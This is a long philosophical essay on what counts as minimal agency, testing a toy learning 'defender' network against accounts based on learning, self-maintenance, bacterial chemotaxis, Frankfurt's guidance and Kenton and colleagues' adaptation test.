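In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings in preparation for its next interactions with them. At the lowest level, modelling means only putting inputs into categories, so almost any system that sorts information counts as an agent. Agents become more complex as their models do. The second level consists of systems with feedback among their own models, the third of systems that choose by weighting stored patterns from their past, and the fourth of systems that imagine situations they have never met.

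The threshold is extremely low. A particle with no parts can't be an agent because it has no internal structure to organise anything with. But Barzegar and colleagues accept that even a single electron might in principle qualify, if it could sort its interactions by its position and spin and if this sorting shaped what it did next. They respond to the charge that their definition is too permissive by arguing that it still excludes some physical systems, and that richer features such as intention can be added at higher levels.

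The hard-wired defender in the toy system therefore probably qualifies, since it sorts its inputs into left and right arrows and uses the result to move. The basic PS model ranks higher because its weights come from past interactions. Neither represents the consequences of its moves, as the devaluation test requires. Modelling in the physicists' broad sense therefore doesn't support the view that agents act for outcomes.

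Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, set a much higher standard. They require an agent to have intentionality (its actions rest on its own beliefs and desires), rationality (its actions follow sensibly from its model of the world) and explainability (an observer can trace each action back to the internal states that caused it). Their example is a system built on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a system keeps probabilities for the hidden state of its surroundings and for what it will observe. Its beliefs are its probabilities for the hidden state. Its desires are a separate set of probabilities, which makes preferred observations more probable in advance. It chooses the actions that it expects to bring it closest to its preferences and to reduce its uncertainty.

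Such a system passes the devaluation test by construction. Removing its preference for cheese changes its next choice but not its beliefs about where the cheese is. The basic PS model is equally transparent, since one can trace every output to a weight, but the weight is explained by past rewards rather than by a belief or a desire.

Wilson and colleagues also try to measure degrees of agency. Their simulated T-shaped maze has cheese at one end of the crossbar, chosen at random, and an electric shock at the other. The system can go left, go right, or first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it has to stay there. They measure empowerment, the largest amount of information that a choice of action can carry about the next observation. When each of *n* actions leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ *n* bits.

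At the start, going left and going right each give the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the system has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. After visiting the cue, it knows what each of the three actions will produce, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If it goes left or right first, every further action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. Wilson and colleagues treat 1 bit as intermediate agency, 1.585 bits as high agency and 0 as low agency.

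However, the same system moves from one grade to another in a single step, which suggests that empowerment measures a system's situation more than what kind of thing it is. When a right arrow appears, for example, all three defenders have 1 bit of empowerment, including the random one, because moving right leads to a block and moving left to a miss. The calculation allows for any way of choosing and ignores how the system actually chooses. Wilson and colleagues distinguish the control that a situation offers from the control that a system believes it has. The second would separate an active-inference system from the PS model, which has no beliefs about the effects of its moves. Wilson and colleagues also note that a more detailed list of observations can make empowerment maximal from the start.

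In the maze example, the researchers set the system's beliefs and preferences by hand, so it satisfies the belief and desire conditions without having learned how the maze works. On Räz's account, its mechanism belongs to its designers and it is not an agent. The trained PS defender, by contrast, learned its responses but does not produce them for the sake of any outcome. Learning and acting for an outcome are therefore independent requirements, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

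### A higher grade of agency, or its beginning?

Defenders of learning can accept all the experimental results and reply that they reveal a higher grade of agency rather than the point where agency begins. Heyes and Dickinson's claim leaves room for this reply, because it concerns when we may explain an animal's behaviour by beliefs and desires, which is a narrower question than when an animal acts. Butlin's two levels also allow the reply. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* similarly lists acting for reasons as one of several dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness and autonomy.

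Adams's well-trained rats give the reply its best support. The rats' pressing depended on whether they still wanted the food after 100 rewarded presses, but not after 500. If only goal-directed behaviour is action, the rats stopped acting once they had practised enough, and a person who walks from the car to the front door while deep in conversation is not acting either. It seems more natural to say that both still act, but without thinking about the goal. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of philosophical teaching notes, argues further that habitual processes direct actions to outcomes. On that view, an account of such actions that mentions only belief, desire and intention is incomplete.

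The habits of the person and the rat may count as actions because they belong to creatures that also act for outcomes. The person on the way to the door can stop on remembering that the keys are in the car, and the rat once pressed because it wanted food. Everything the basic PS model has done has been out of habit, so its habits can't count as actions for the same reason. The example of the rat therefore shows that not every action has to pass the devaluation test, but it does not show that something could be an agent if none of its behaviour ever passed.

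For minimal agency, the reply still seems the better choice. Requiring belief and desire, even in the thin form that a few outcome nodes would satisfy, brings back much of the standard theory of intentional action, which the search for a simpler kind of agency was meant to do without. There is a theorem that a system able to achieve a broad enough range of goals must contain a model of its world, but it does not apply to the defender, which has at most one goal. Anyone who gives this reply does need another feature to distinguish the PS model's habits from a thermostat's switching, and learning is the obvious candidate.

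The devaluation test also assumes that an agent's own experience can change what an outcome is worth to it. An outcome node would not provide this. The rats turned against their food because it had made them ill, whereas a block is worth 1 to the defender because the experimenter chose that number, and it would become worthless only if the experimenter changed it.

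## The view that an agent must maintain itself

Some philosophers and biologists think that agency begins with systems that must act to keep themselves going. A rat that finds no food will die, but a defender that never blocks the attacker comes to no harm. An undamped network that misses a thousand times in a row still has exactly the weights it started with. On this view, a trained network is not an agent, while a bacterium may be one even though it has learned nothing.

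In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) describes an agent as a physical system that can act on its own behalf, such as a bacterium swimming towards glucose. He tentatively requires that it can reproduce and can perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, in which it takes in energy, does work and returns to its starting state, as an engine does. Reproduction seems the wrong test, since a mule cannot reproduce but can still act on its own behalf. Self-maintenance better explains what "on its own behalf" means.

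### Three conditions

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions that are meant to be jointly sufficient for minimal agency:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to say where it ends.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is a source of activity in its exchange with the surroundings.
- **Normativity:** this activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

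Their examples show what each condition excludes.

| Exchange | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water passing through a cell's membrane by osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| A person's tremor in Parkinson's disease | yes | yes | no | no |
| A kitten being warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

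In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds in the molecules that the reactions need. A pen, paper and a lamp, by contrast, make up a workplace only because somebody uses them as one. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise the cell's mutual dependence into a test for what belongs to a system. Each process must depend on at least one other process in the system and support at least one other, and each would run down if isolated. The sun supports a plant but is not part of it, because nothing in the plant keeps the sun going.

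They also offer a regress argument for individuality. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer would be an agent too and would need a second observer, and so on. But the regress stops if some agents draw their own boundaries, and others could still get theirs from us. A better reason for requiring individuality is that a standard of success must belong to something.

Asymmetry is harder to define. We can't simply look for the side that supplies the energy, because a gliding bird spends very little and still steers. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at the conditions under which the system and its surroundings affect each other. If *S* is the state of the system and *p* stands for the conditions that it can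 alter, then for some stretch of time

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

so the change in the conditions depends on the system's state. The diver's leg muscles exchange solid ground for free fall, and nothing similar happens in the person who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often has a choice between treating something as a condition and treating it as one more variable, and Abel and colleagues argue that all the conditions depend on such choices.

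Normativity requires the possibility of failure, which is why it doesn't apply to a planet moving under gravity. A cell can fail to keep its reactions running fast enough to replace what decays. Some surroundings are therefore good for the cell and others bad, regardless of what anyone thinks.

### Maintaining oneself and acting on the world

A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat vaporises the wax it burns, but it does not adjust its supply of wax when it is about to go out. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), uses "autonomous" for a system that actively maintains its identity, for example by adjusting its internal organisation. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, build on this definition and say that an agent must also change its surroundings to its own benefit, so a cell that only repaired its membrane would be autonomous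 but not an agent.

Moreno distinguishes the question of which known agent is the simplest from the question of what the simplest possible agent would be, whether it arose naturally or in a laboratory. The second question is more radical because it concerns the materials and organisation that any agent needs. He argues that to answer it we still have to study how living things became agents. Räz instead chose an artificial system because its workings are easy to read. If Moreno is right, such a system may be easy to read partly because it lacks the organisation that an agent needs.

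According to Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), the simplest living things build themselves and act on their surroundings through the same kinds of chemical process, so the two activities are aspects of one organisation. The PS defender acts on its surroundings in a thin sense, but it does not build anything.

### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning its flagella, long filaments driven by rotary motors. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, ending up facing a roughly random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

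The cell moves towards food by changing how often it tumbles, because it cannot steer. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells under a microscope and found that runs towards an attractive chemical lasted longer than runs away from it. In a simplified example, a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards food and 1 second away from it. It gains 30 micrometres on a run towards food and loses 20 on a run away. If each tumble makes the two directions equally likely, the cell gains 5 micrometres per run on average, more than twice its own length. After a thousand runs, which take less than 25 minutes, it is about half a centimetre closer.

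To do this, the cell has to detect whether conditions are improving. It is so small that concentrations at its two ends hardly differ, so it compares the present concentration with that of the last few seconds. Receptors on its surface control the activity of a protein that makes the motors turn clockwise. When more of the attractive chemical binds to the receptors, the protein becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. An enzyme slowly attaches small chemical groups to the receptors, which returns the protein's activity to its usual level if the concentration stays constant. The number of these groups is a record of recent concentrations, and the protein's activity reflects the difference between that record and the present concentration.

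Barandiaran and colleagues point out that we see a cell moving through space towards a source, but the cell has access to only one quantity that rises and falls. The cell's responses tend to make this quantity higher later on.

So the cell's behaviour is at least as simple as the defender's, and it is partly random. The cell also does not learn in Räz's sense, because its record lasts only seconds and the rule that connects the record to tumbling stays the same. Barandiaran and colleagues find a reason why one result is better than another for the cell, but not for the defender. The cell needs food to keep producing its membrane, receptors and motors. In poor enough surroundings, a cell that tumbled at the wrong times would die.

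### The defender's reward is not its own

The PS model clearly fails this test. Barandiaran and colleagues say that we should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a system that optimises an externally fixed function. The reward in the invasion game is such a norm. Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether a machine or its creator would judge if the machine's "actions" had succeeded. In the invasion game the creator does, having written the criterion for success into the program. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) likewise deny that the AI systems of their time are genuine agents, partly because these systems pursue pre-programmed objectives, but they do not rule out agency in future systems.

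Räz could reply that he requires an agent to own its mechanism, not its goal. An employee, for example, may work out her own way of doing a job although somebody else sets the wage. But she wants the wage for reasons of her own, while the defender's rewards only change its weights. This objection also goes further than the worry that the designer chose the learning rule, because the experimenter's choice of reward determines which habit the defender learns from experience. A defender trained to let every attacker through would own its weights just as fully.

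Whether the network counts as an individual is less clear than it seems, because of damping. In an undamped network, a weight of 10 stays at 10 whether or not the other links exist. With damping, a heavy link lasts only as long as the moves it causes keep earning rewards. The link then resembles a habit that keeps itself going, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that self-maintaining habits could be a basis for agency without metabolism. Damping therefore brings the network a little closer to the self-maintenance the defender is looking for.

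This does not bring the defender close enough to maintaining itself. The links for right arrows and the links for left arrows do not help maintain each other, so they don't form a network of processes that depend on one another. When rewards stop, nothing in the defender acts to restore them. Only the learned bias fades, and with all its weights back at 1, the network works as well as it did when it was new.

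The defender has its best chance of meeting the remaining condition, asymmetry. Its weights determine how it responds, and learning changes them. But it never starts an exchange, because every walk begins when the attacker shows an arrow.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between being an agent and merely behaving like one, and suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for plasticity, the ability to vary one's responses. The defender's result helps answer this doubt about the whole approach. The defender changes its response to the same arrow when the arrow's meaning changes, but it still fails Barandiaran and colleagues' test, so agency in their sense requires more than plasticity.

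### Evolution as the outside designer

A defender of the network can ask whether the bacterium's standard is its own. Natural selection, not the cell, produced the receptors and tied them to the motors, much as the designer tied the network's rewards to its weights.

The usual answer distinguishes between where a standard came from and what makes it apply now. Selection explains why cells have these receptors, but a cell needs food because of how its chemistry works now. If chemists assembled a working cell from simple molecules, it would have no evolutionary past but could still starve. The defender's reward, by contrast, depends on the experimenter in every round.

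This answer works for the need, but less well for the behaviour. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use, and that mutants unable to break down the sugar galactose still swim towards it. This amounts to a devaluation test, which the bacterium fails. Survival supplies a standard by which the mutant's swimming is a mistake, but that standard plays no part in controlling the swimming, because the receptors respond to a chemical's presence whether or not it benefits the cell. The defender is in the opposite position, because its reward shapes everything it learns but doesn't affect whether it continues to exist.

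Barandiaran and colleagues partly foresee the difficulty. The bacterium in their table performs chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) that depends on its metabolism. They also say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, is in effect an external constraint on the agent. Taken strictly, this would count against much of what *E. coli* does. *Biological regulation* (2015), by Bich, Mossio, Moreno and colleagues, instead holds that regulation requires a dedicated subsystem whose activity is decoupled from the processes that build and maintain the organism, and chemotaxis is one of its main examples.

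The second position fits real bacteria better. But if a fixed, decoupled mechanism can be part of an agent, then we can't rule out the hard-wired defender just because its mechanism is fixed. Whether the defender is an agent then depends on what its mechanism serves. The bacterium's mechanism usually helps to maintain the cell that contains it, whereas the defender's has nothing to maintain.

### A defender that can die

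One could try to give the defender something to maintain. Suppose it has a store of 10 units of energy, each round uses 0.6 units, each block adds 1, and the program deletes the network when the store is empty. The random model loses 0.1 units a round on average and lasts a little over 100 rounds. The PS model also begins by guessing, but after one block against each arrow its chance of success is 2/3, which is above the 0.6 needed to keep the store from shrinking on average, so it nearly always survives. The hard-wired model gains 0.4 units every round, so its store never runs out.

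A self-maintenance theorist would probably accept none of the three models. If survival were all that mattered, the hard-wired model would be the best candidate, and learning would count only as a means to it. But the network exists for as long as the computer stores it, and its outputs do nothing to produce or repair it. A programmer could also remove the deletion rule without changing anything else about the defender, whereas a cell's need for energy can't be separated from the rest of its chemistry.

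An artificial agent would therefore need parts that really depend on what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues see no obstacle to this in principle, because they take life to be sufficient for agency but not necessary. The work they think promising includes simulated cells and oil droplets that propel themselves through water. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that their conditions don't mention being alive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces the same idea from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

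Soto and Sonnenschein hold that only cells show minimal agency, and that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it. One of their reasons is that a hammer can be made of many materials, while what an organism does is inseparable from the proteins and membranes that do it. This may be true of the organisms we know, but it doesn't follow that no other material could support the same kind of organisation.

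### Is agency beyond computation?

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2024 that agency is not computational. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem whose possible inputs and outputs are specified in advance. Nothing in an organism's world comes labelled as relevant, so the organism has to pick out what matters before there is any problem to solve. Another algorithm could not do this, because it too would need a list of the things that might matter. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms can do it because they have to keep producing themselves, so some things matter to them from the start.

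The toy system illustrates their point well. The defender has only two arrows, two moves and a number for success, and somebody else chose all of them.

Yet the bacterium is similar. It has about five kinds of chemical receptor and cannot grow a new kind when a new chemical turns out to be useful. Evolution selected those receptors over many generations. Soto and Sonnenschein stress that evolution creates possibilities nobody could have listed in advance, as when the swim bladder of fish gave bacteria a new place to live, but that point concerns lineages, not individual organisms. If an agent must work out for itself what is relevant, a single bacterium may not be an agent, and this view would lose its model case.

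The argument also seems to support only a weaker conclusion. Even if no list of relevant things could be complete, a computer might still be able to reproduce, step by step, what a particular cell does in a particular drop of water. The program running such a simulation may have nothing at stake. That would show that running the right algorithm is not enough to make an agent, as Barandiaran and colleagues already hold, but not that agents do anything an algorithm could not imitate.

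### Burge's primitive agency

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also finds agency in very simple organisms, but he bases it on how their behaviour arises rather than on self-maintenance. He defines primitive agency as coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities and not merely from a subsystem. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by coordinating the beating of the tiny hairs that cover it, and this already counts as primitive agency. It does not need to represent where it is going or to have learned to swim. Fulda similarly places bacteria between automata and thinkers, and defines agency as a capacity to respond to the opportunities that the surroundings offer.

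Burge and the self-maintenance theorists agree about many cases for different reasons. Both can deny that a tremor is an action, Burge because it comes from a subsystem, and Barandiaran and colleagues because it answers to no standard of the person's own. They differ over behaviour that harms the organism. When a moth flies into a candle, Burge can count the flight as an action because the whole animal is moving in a coordinated way. Barandiaran and colleagues require that what an agent does contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make it up, and this flight ends them. To count it as an action, they would have to say that flight of this kind usually helps the moth, or that it serves some other self-sustaining process in the moth. Burge's view handles the case more easily, since agents often do things that are bad for them.

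One weakness of Burge's account is that it assumes a whole organism with a centre, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues try to say what makes something a whole. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers whether Burge's "central" capacities might be those that depend on a cell's nucleus or on a central nervous system, and concludes that no observation could refute the account, which makes it trivial. A bacterium has neither a nucleus nor a nervous system, so either proposal would leave it without a centre.

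Pollon would instead look for organisms that move towards the best overall place for them when several needs compete, such as getting light and avoiding a harmful chemical. An experimenter can test for this by varying one feature at a time. The invasion game doesn't allow such a test, because each arrow has one correct move and the defender never has to give up one good for another.

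## Whether learning differs from following a fixed rule

Räz needs a more precise idea of learning than someone who bases agency on prediction, goals or survival, because he uses learning to distinguish the PS defender, his candidate agent, from devices that merely carry out their designers' instructions. But the PS defender also carries out instructions. Its designers wrote its learning rule before the game began, and nothing that happens in the game changes that rule.

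### A hard-wired model that adjusts

Räz raises this difficulty himself by describing an improved hard-wired model. The first time an arrow appears, the model makes one of its two moves. If that move blocks the attacker, the model repeats it the next time the arrow appears. If not, it makes the other move. It therefore misses at most four times, once per arrow at the start of the game and once per arrow after the arrows change their meaning. A PS defender with damping of 0.02 misses about one attack in 25 for as long as the game lasts.

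Räz grants that the improved model learns in a weak sense. It follows a history-dependent rule, so its moves depend on past inputs and results as well as on the present arrow. He still doesn't consider it a candidate agent, because its designers settled in advance how it reacts to every possible history. This makes it, in his view, "nothing more than a database". He thinks a system learns in the right way only if contact with the world can change the function that produces its outputs.

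This model can be built with a database, but a much simpler way is to store one bit for each arrow. The bit records the move to make next, and the model flips it after a miss. Experience changes the bits just as it changes the weights in the PS model, and in both cases the designers decided how those changes happen.

With extreme settings, the PS model behaves almost like the improved hard-wired model. Suppose there is only one arrow, damping is 1 and a block earns a reward of 1,000. After a block, the link just used has a weight of 1,001 and the other a weight of 1, so the defender repeats its move with a probability of 99.9 per cent. After a miss, full damping returns both weights to 1 and the defender guesses. The only sizeable difference is that the improved model would switch after a miss. If one is a learner and the other a database, Räz has to say at what setting learning stops, or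 why guessing rather than switching after a miss matters so much.

### One formula for every history

The objection doesn't depend on extreme settings. Without damping and with a reward of 1, the weight of a link is 1 plus the number of rewards it has earned. In a game with two moves, the chance of an output is therefore

(1 + past rewards for this output to this input) ÷ (2 + all past rewards for this input)

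If a defender has blocked nine attacks by moving right at a right arrow and then, after the reversal, two by moving left at the same arrow, its chance of moving left next time is 3/13, or about 23 per cent. Damping makes the formula longer because older rewards count for less. But the formula is still one rule that gives the chance of every move after every history, and the designers could have written it down before the game began.

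If Räz's complaint disqualifies the improved model, it disqualifies the PS model as well. The PS designers specified odds instead of definite moves, but that doesn't exempt their model, because Räz doesn't think choosing at random brings a system any closer to agency.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses the same puzzle. A machine's complete rules must cover whatever might happen to it, so it is unclear how learning could change them. Turing answers that the complete rules stay the same, and learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a time. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which a legislature can pass and repeal laws while the procedure for passing them stays the same. In the PS model, the learning rule corresponds to the constitution, and "at a right arrow, go right ten times in eleven" corresponds to one of the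 laws. This explains how a system can learn while following a fixed rule, but it doesn't help Räz, because the improved model also has a constitution ("switch after a miss") and laws that change under it.

Räz suggests making the learning rule more flexible. *Benchmarking projective simulation in navigation problems* (Melnikov, Makmal and Briegel, 2018) mentions a version of projective simulation that does this by learning its own damping and glow settings, although it takes longer to learn. But some fixed procedure has to adjust those settings, so the system as a whole still follows one rule, whatever its history.

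Whether even the original hard-wired defender, which always follows the arrow, has changing laws depends on how we describe it. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as any function from histories to probabilities of outputs. They prove that every such agent can count as switching between simpler behaviours, for infinitely many choices of those behaviours, and they treat this switching as the behavioural signature of learning. If the simpler behaviours are "always go right" and "always go left", the hard-wired defender switches whenever the arrow changes, so it never stops learning, which nobody would want to say. If learning is to matter for agency, something has to make one description better than another.

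### Four numbers or an enormous table

Fixed rules differ in how much memory they need, as Räz's word "database" suggests. Each round of the invasion game can go eight ways, because there are two arrows, two moves and two results. After ten rounds there are about 1.07 billion possible histories, and after 100 rounds about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table with an entry for every history could reproduce the PS defender's odds exactly, but nobody could build it. The PS defender needs only four numbers. They grow as rewards accumulate, but each still fits into 20 bits after a million rounds.

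In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length in an enormous table, and replies by looking up a way to continue the current one. The machine could talk like an intelligent person, but Block denies that it has any intelligence.

Räz could say the same about agency. A table's author fixes its entries in advance, and past rewards only select which entry applies. The PS defender's weights result from past rewards, and it uses the same two weights to respond to every right arrow.

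Hanoch Ben-Yami's reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault lies in its conversation rather than its inner workings. The machine can only give the answers its programmers supplied, like a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him. If this is why it lacks intelligence, then who wrote the replies matters and the size of the table doesn't. This is close to Räz's concern with ownership.

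Räz also makes a practical argument based on the grid-world maze. He imagines a hard-wired model that searches the grid in a spiral until it finds the goal and from then on looks up the shortest path. On a grid of *n* by *n* squares, this model needs *n*² − 1 stored paths to cover every position of the goal. If walls can stand anywhere, it needs a new set of paths for every layout. Each square either has a wall or doesn't, so there are 2^(*n*²) layouts. Räz gives the larger figure of e^(*n*²), but both are exponential. The standard maze has six rows of nine squares, which allow about 18 quadrillion layouts.

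The PS model needs at most 216 weights for that maze, four for each square. The glow mechanism spreads the final reward over earlier moves. In Melnikov and colleagues' version, a link last used *l* moves before the end gets (1 − η)^*l* of the reward, where η is the rate at which the glow fades. On the shortest path, the first of the 14 moves gets about 25 per cent of the reward if η is 0.1, but less than 3 per cent if η is 0.24. With the lower rate, the model learned within 50 trials to reach the goal in an average of 15.6 moves. With the higher rate, it learned more slowly but averaged 14.1 moves by the end of 500 trials.

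This comparison is too favourable to the learner. Its 216 weights contain a solution to only one maze, and it has to learn again if the walls move, whereas the giant database covers every maze. A programmer could also replace the database with a short program that records the walls it bumps into and then calculates the shortest path. This takes very little memory and no learned weights. Räz is aware that the database is a naive way to build the hard-wired model, but his argument from memory works only against that version.

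In the invasion game, judging by economy even wrongly favours the improved hard-wired model, which needs two bits, over the PS model, which needs four numbers. Two bits have only four combinations, so a table with four rows would give the same answers, and at that size the difference between looking up an answer and applying a rule hardly matters.

The improved model needs little memory because it keeps only the latest result. Suppose a right arrow precedes an attack on the right only 80 per cent of the time. The improved model switches after every miss, including those due to chance, so in the long run it moves right 80 per cent of the time and blocks 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of the attacks. An undamped PS defender adds up its rewards over the whole game and gradually approaches 80 per cent, the best result possible. The PS defender learns more from the same experience because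 its rule uses more of the past, but that is no reason to say that only one of them learns.

### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This test doesn't depend on how a system stores its past. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

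Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30 per cent. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will go left instead. Kenton and colleagues also check why the mouse changes. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should make no difference to its policy.

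This test works even for a system with only two possible moves, whose behaviour leaves little to compress in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of description lengths. The reversal experiment is almost the same test, since it changes which move blocks the attacker. The PS defender adapts after enough rounds and the improved hard-wired model after only one miss per arrow, while the random model and the original hard-wired model don't adapt. By this test, the improved model therefore belongs with the PS defender, contrary to what Räz says.

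Turing suggested another possible mark of learning, which is that learned processes never produce a completely certain result, because if they did, they could not be unlearned. This fits the PS defender, which recovers from the reversal only because it sometimes takes the lighter link. The improved model is a counterexample, since it makes its chosen move with certainty and still drops it after a single miss.

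The PS model fails the devaluation test, but the adaptation test is easier to pass because it gives the system time to relearn. Applying it also means deciding what the policy is. After the reversal, the improved model and the PS defender both change their moves, but neither changes its rule for choosing them. The original objection therefore becomes a question about what to call a policy. In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one commenter doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Kenton's team replies that repeated games provide a natural division. In a repeated game, the policy is the behaviour the system settles into after many rounds under the same conditions. This definition seems reasonable for both defenders, and under it both adapt.

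### Can a thermostat inherit agency?

A thermostat would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

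Someone in the *Discovering Agents* discussion asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The reply is that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objects that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to call a system plus its history an agent.

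Leventov's objection is hard to avoid in the invasion game. If the arrows had meant the opposite, the designers of the original hard-wired defender would have wired it the other way round, so the defender and its designers together pass the test. But if that made the defender itself an agent, the test could no longer distinguish it from a system that adapts on its own. It is clearer to say that the designers did the adapting and the defender is the product, just as a key is the product of a locksmith who would have cut it differently for another lock.

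The reply in the discussion also mentions "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and do not merely inherit agency. Humans would qualify because we can adapt to new surroundings without evolving again. By this standard, the PS defender and the improved model are proper agents only with respect to certain changes. Both can adapt if the arrows change their meaning, but not if the reward does. If the reward came whenever the attacker got through, both would learn to let him in, and only their designers could correct that. Humans have limits of this kind too, but can adapt to a far wider range of changes. Systems can therefore be ranked by how well they adapt, with the improved model above the thermostat, but this doesn't give a sharp line between systems that own their responses and systems that inherit them.

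### What the designers did not foresee

Räz's remaining reason for preferring the PS model is that the designers of the improved model "have anticipated what will happen". This is not true of the model he describes, because its designers don't need to know what the arrows mean, or whether and when they will reverse. They need to know only that one of two moves is right, which the designers of the PS defender also know.

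An observer's ignorance of how a system works is also a poor test of learning in general. Turing thought it important that a learning machine's teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it, even when able to predict some of its behaviour. But he also wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. The program learned nothing, yet its behaviour was so hard to predict that he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a new number.

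A system can also learn something its designer foresaw. A mother may know exactly what her son will learn from touching a hot stove, but he still learns it himself. If a designer's foresight meant that the learning was not the system's own, one of two identical defenders could be an agent and the other not, only because their designers knew different amounts.

Whether the result depended on the designer's knowledge matters more. Dretske's argument shows that the original hard-wired defender's moves depended on this knowledge, while the trained PS defender's did not. But the improved model's moves don't depend on it either. Räz could therefore reject or accept both the trained PS defender and the improved model, but he has no good reason to accept only one. Accepting both seems better. The improved model then counts as a very poor learner, with two bits of memory. Giant tables remain a separate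 case because the only thing that changes is where the system looks in them.

### Behaviour that no one had to learn

Even if this settles what learning is, an agent might not need to learn. In 1978, Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs a boy moves in the same way by pulling strings. Only the first spider guides its own movements, and Frankfurt thought this contrast was as real for spiders as for people. The contrast doesn't seem to depend on whether the spider learned to walk.

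Räz explains control by much the same contrast. By that standard, the boy controls the second spider and nobody else controls the first. Räz would have to reply that evolution controls the first spider, as the designer controls the hard-wired defender. But the designer chose the defender's moves to block attacks, while evolution has no intentions. Kenton's group takes a position closer to Räz's in the online discussion, suggesting in a reply that an ant probably isn't quite a proper agent.

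Frankfurt explains guidance as readiness to correct a movement. A driver who lets the car coast downhill is still guiding it if he would brake or steer when necessary. A spider whose foot slips can likewise adjust its other legs, even if the way it adjusts is entirely inborn. Most real spiders can learn something, but Frankfurt's account explains why they seem like agents without appealing to that ability. Burge's account of swimming paramecia also supports the view that agency does not require learning.

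One can accept the spider as an agent without accepting the original hard-wired defender as one. The defender's move is a single step, and nothing in the defender monitors or corrects that step as it happens. The same is true of the PS defender, so on Frankfurt's account neither defender guides its moves, even though the PS defender learns.

### Frozen and copied weights

An agent might also need to learn at some times but not at others. Suppose a defender has blocked nine attacks for each arrow, and an engineer then switches off its learning rule. It will block ten attacks in eleven while the arrows keep their meanings, and one in eleven if those meanings change. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which builds on Abel and Precup's definition, would describe the defender as having stopped learning, because its behaviour is now permanently fixed.

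Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is in general not an agent once it is frozen, although the training process that produced it is. Räz's account suggests that the frozen defender is still an agent, because it acquired its weights through its own experience and switching off the learning rule doesn't change that. Human amnesia gives this view some support, since someone with severe amnesia, who can hardly form new memories, still acts when he makes tea. But he can also look for the sugar if it isn't in its usual place, and the frozen defender has no comparable flexibility.

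A new defender with copied weights is the reverse case. It can still learn, but on Räz's account it doesn't own the weights it starts with. It could come to own them gradually. If its weights for an arrow start at 10 and 1, it would need 11 blocks of its own before half the total weight came from its own experience, whereas an untrained defender needs only two.

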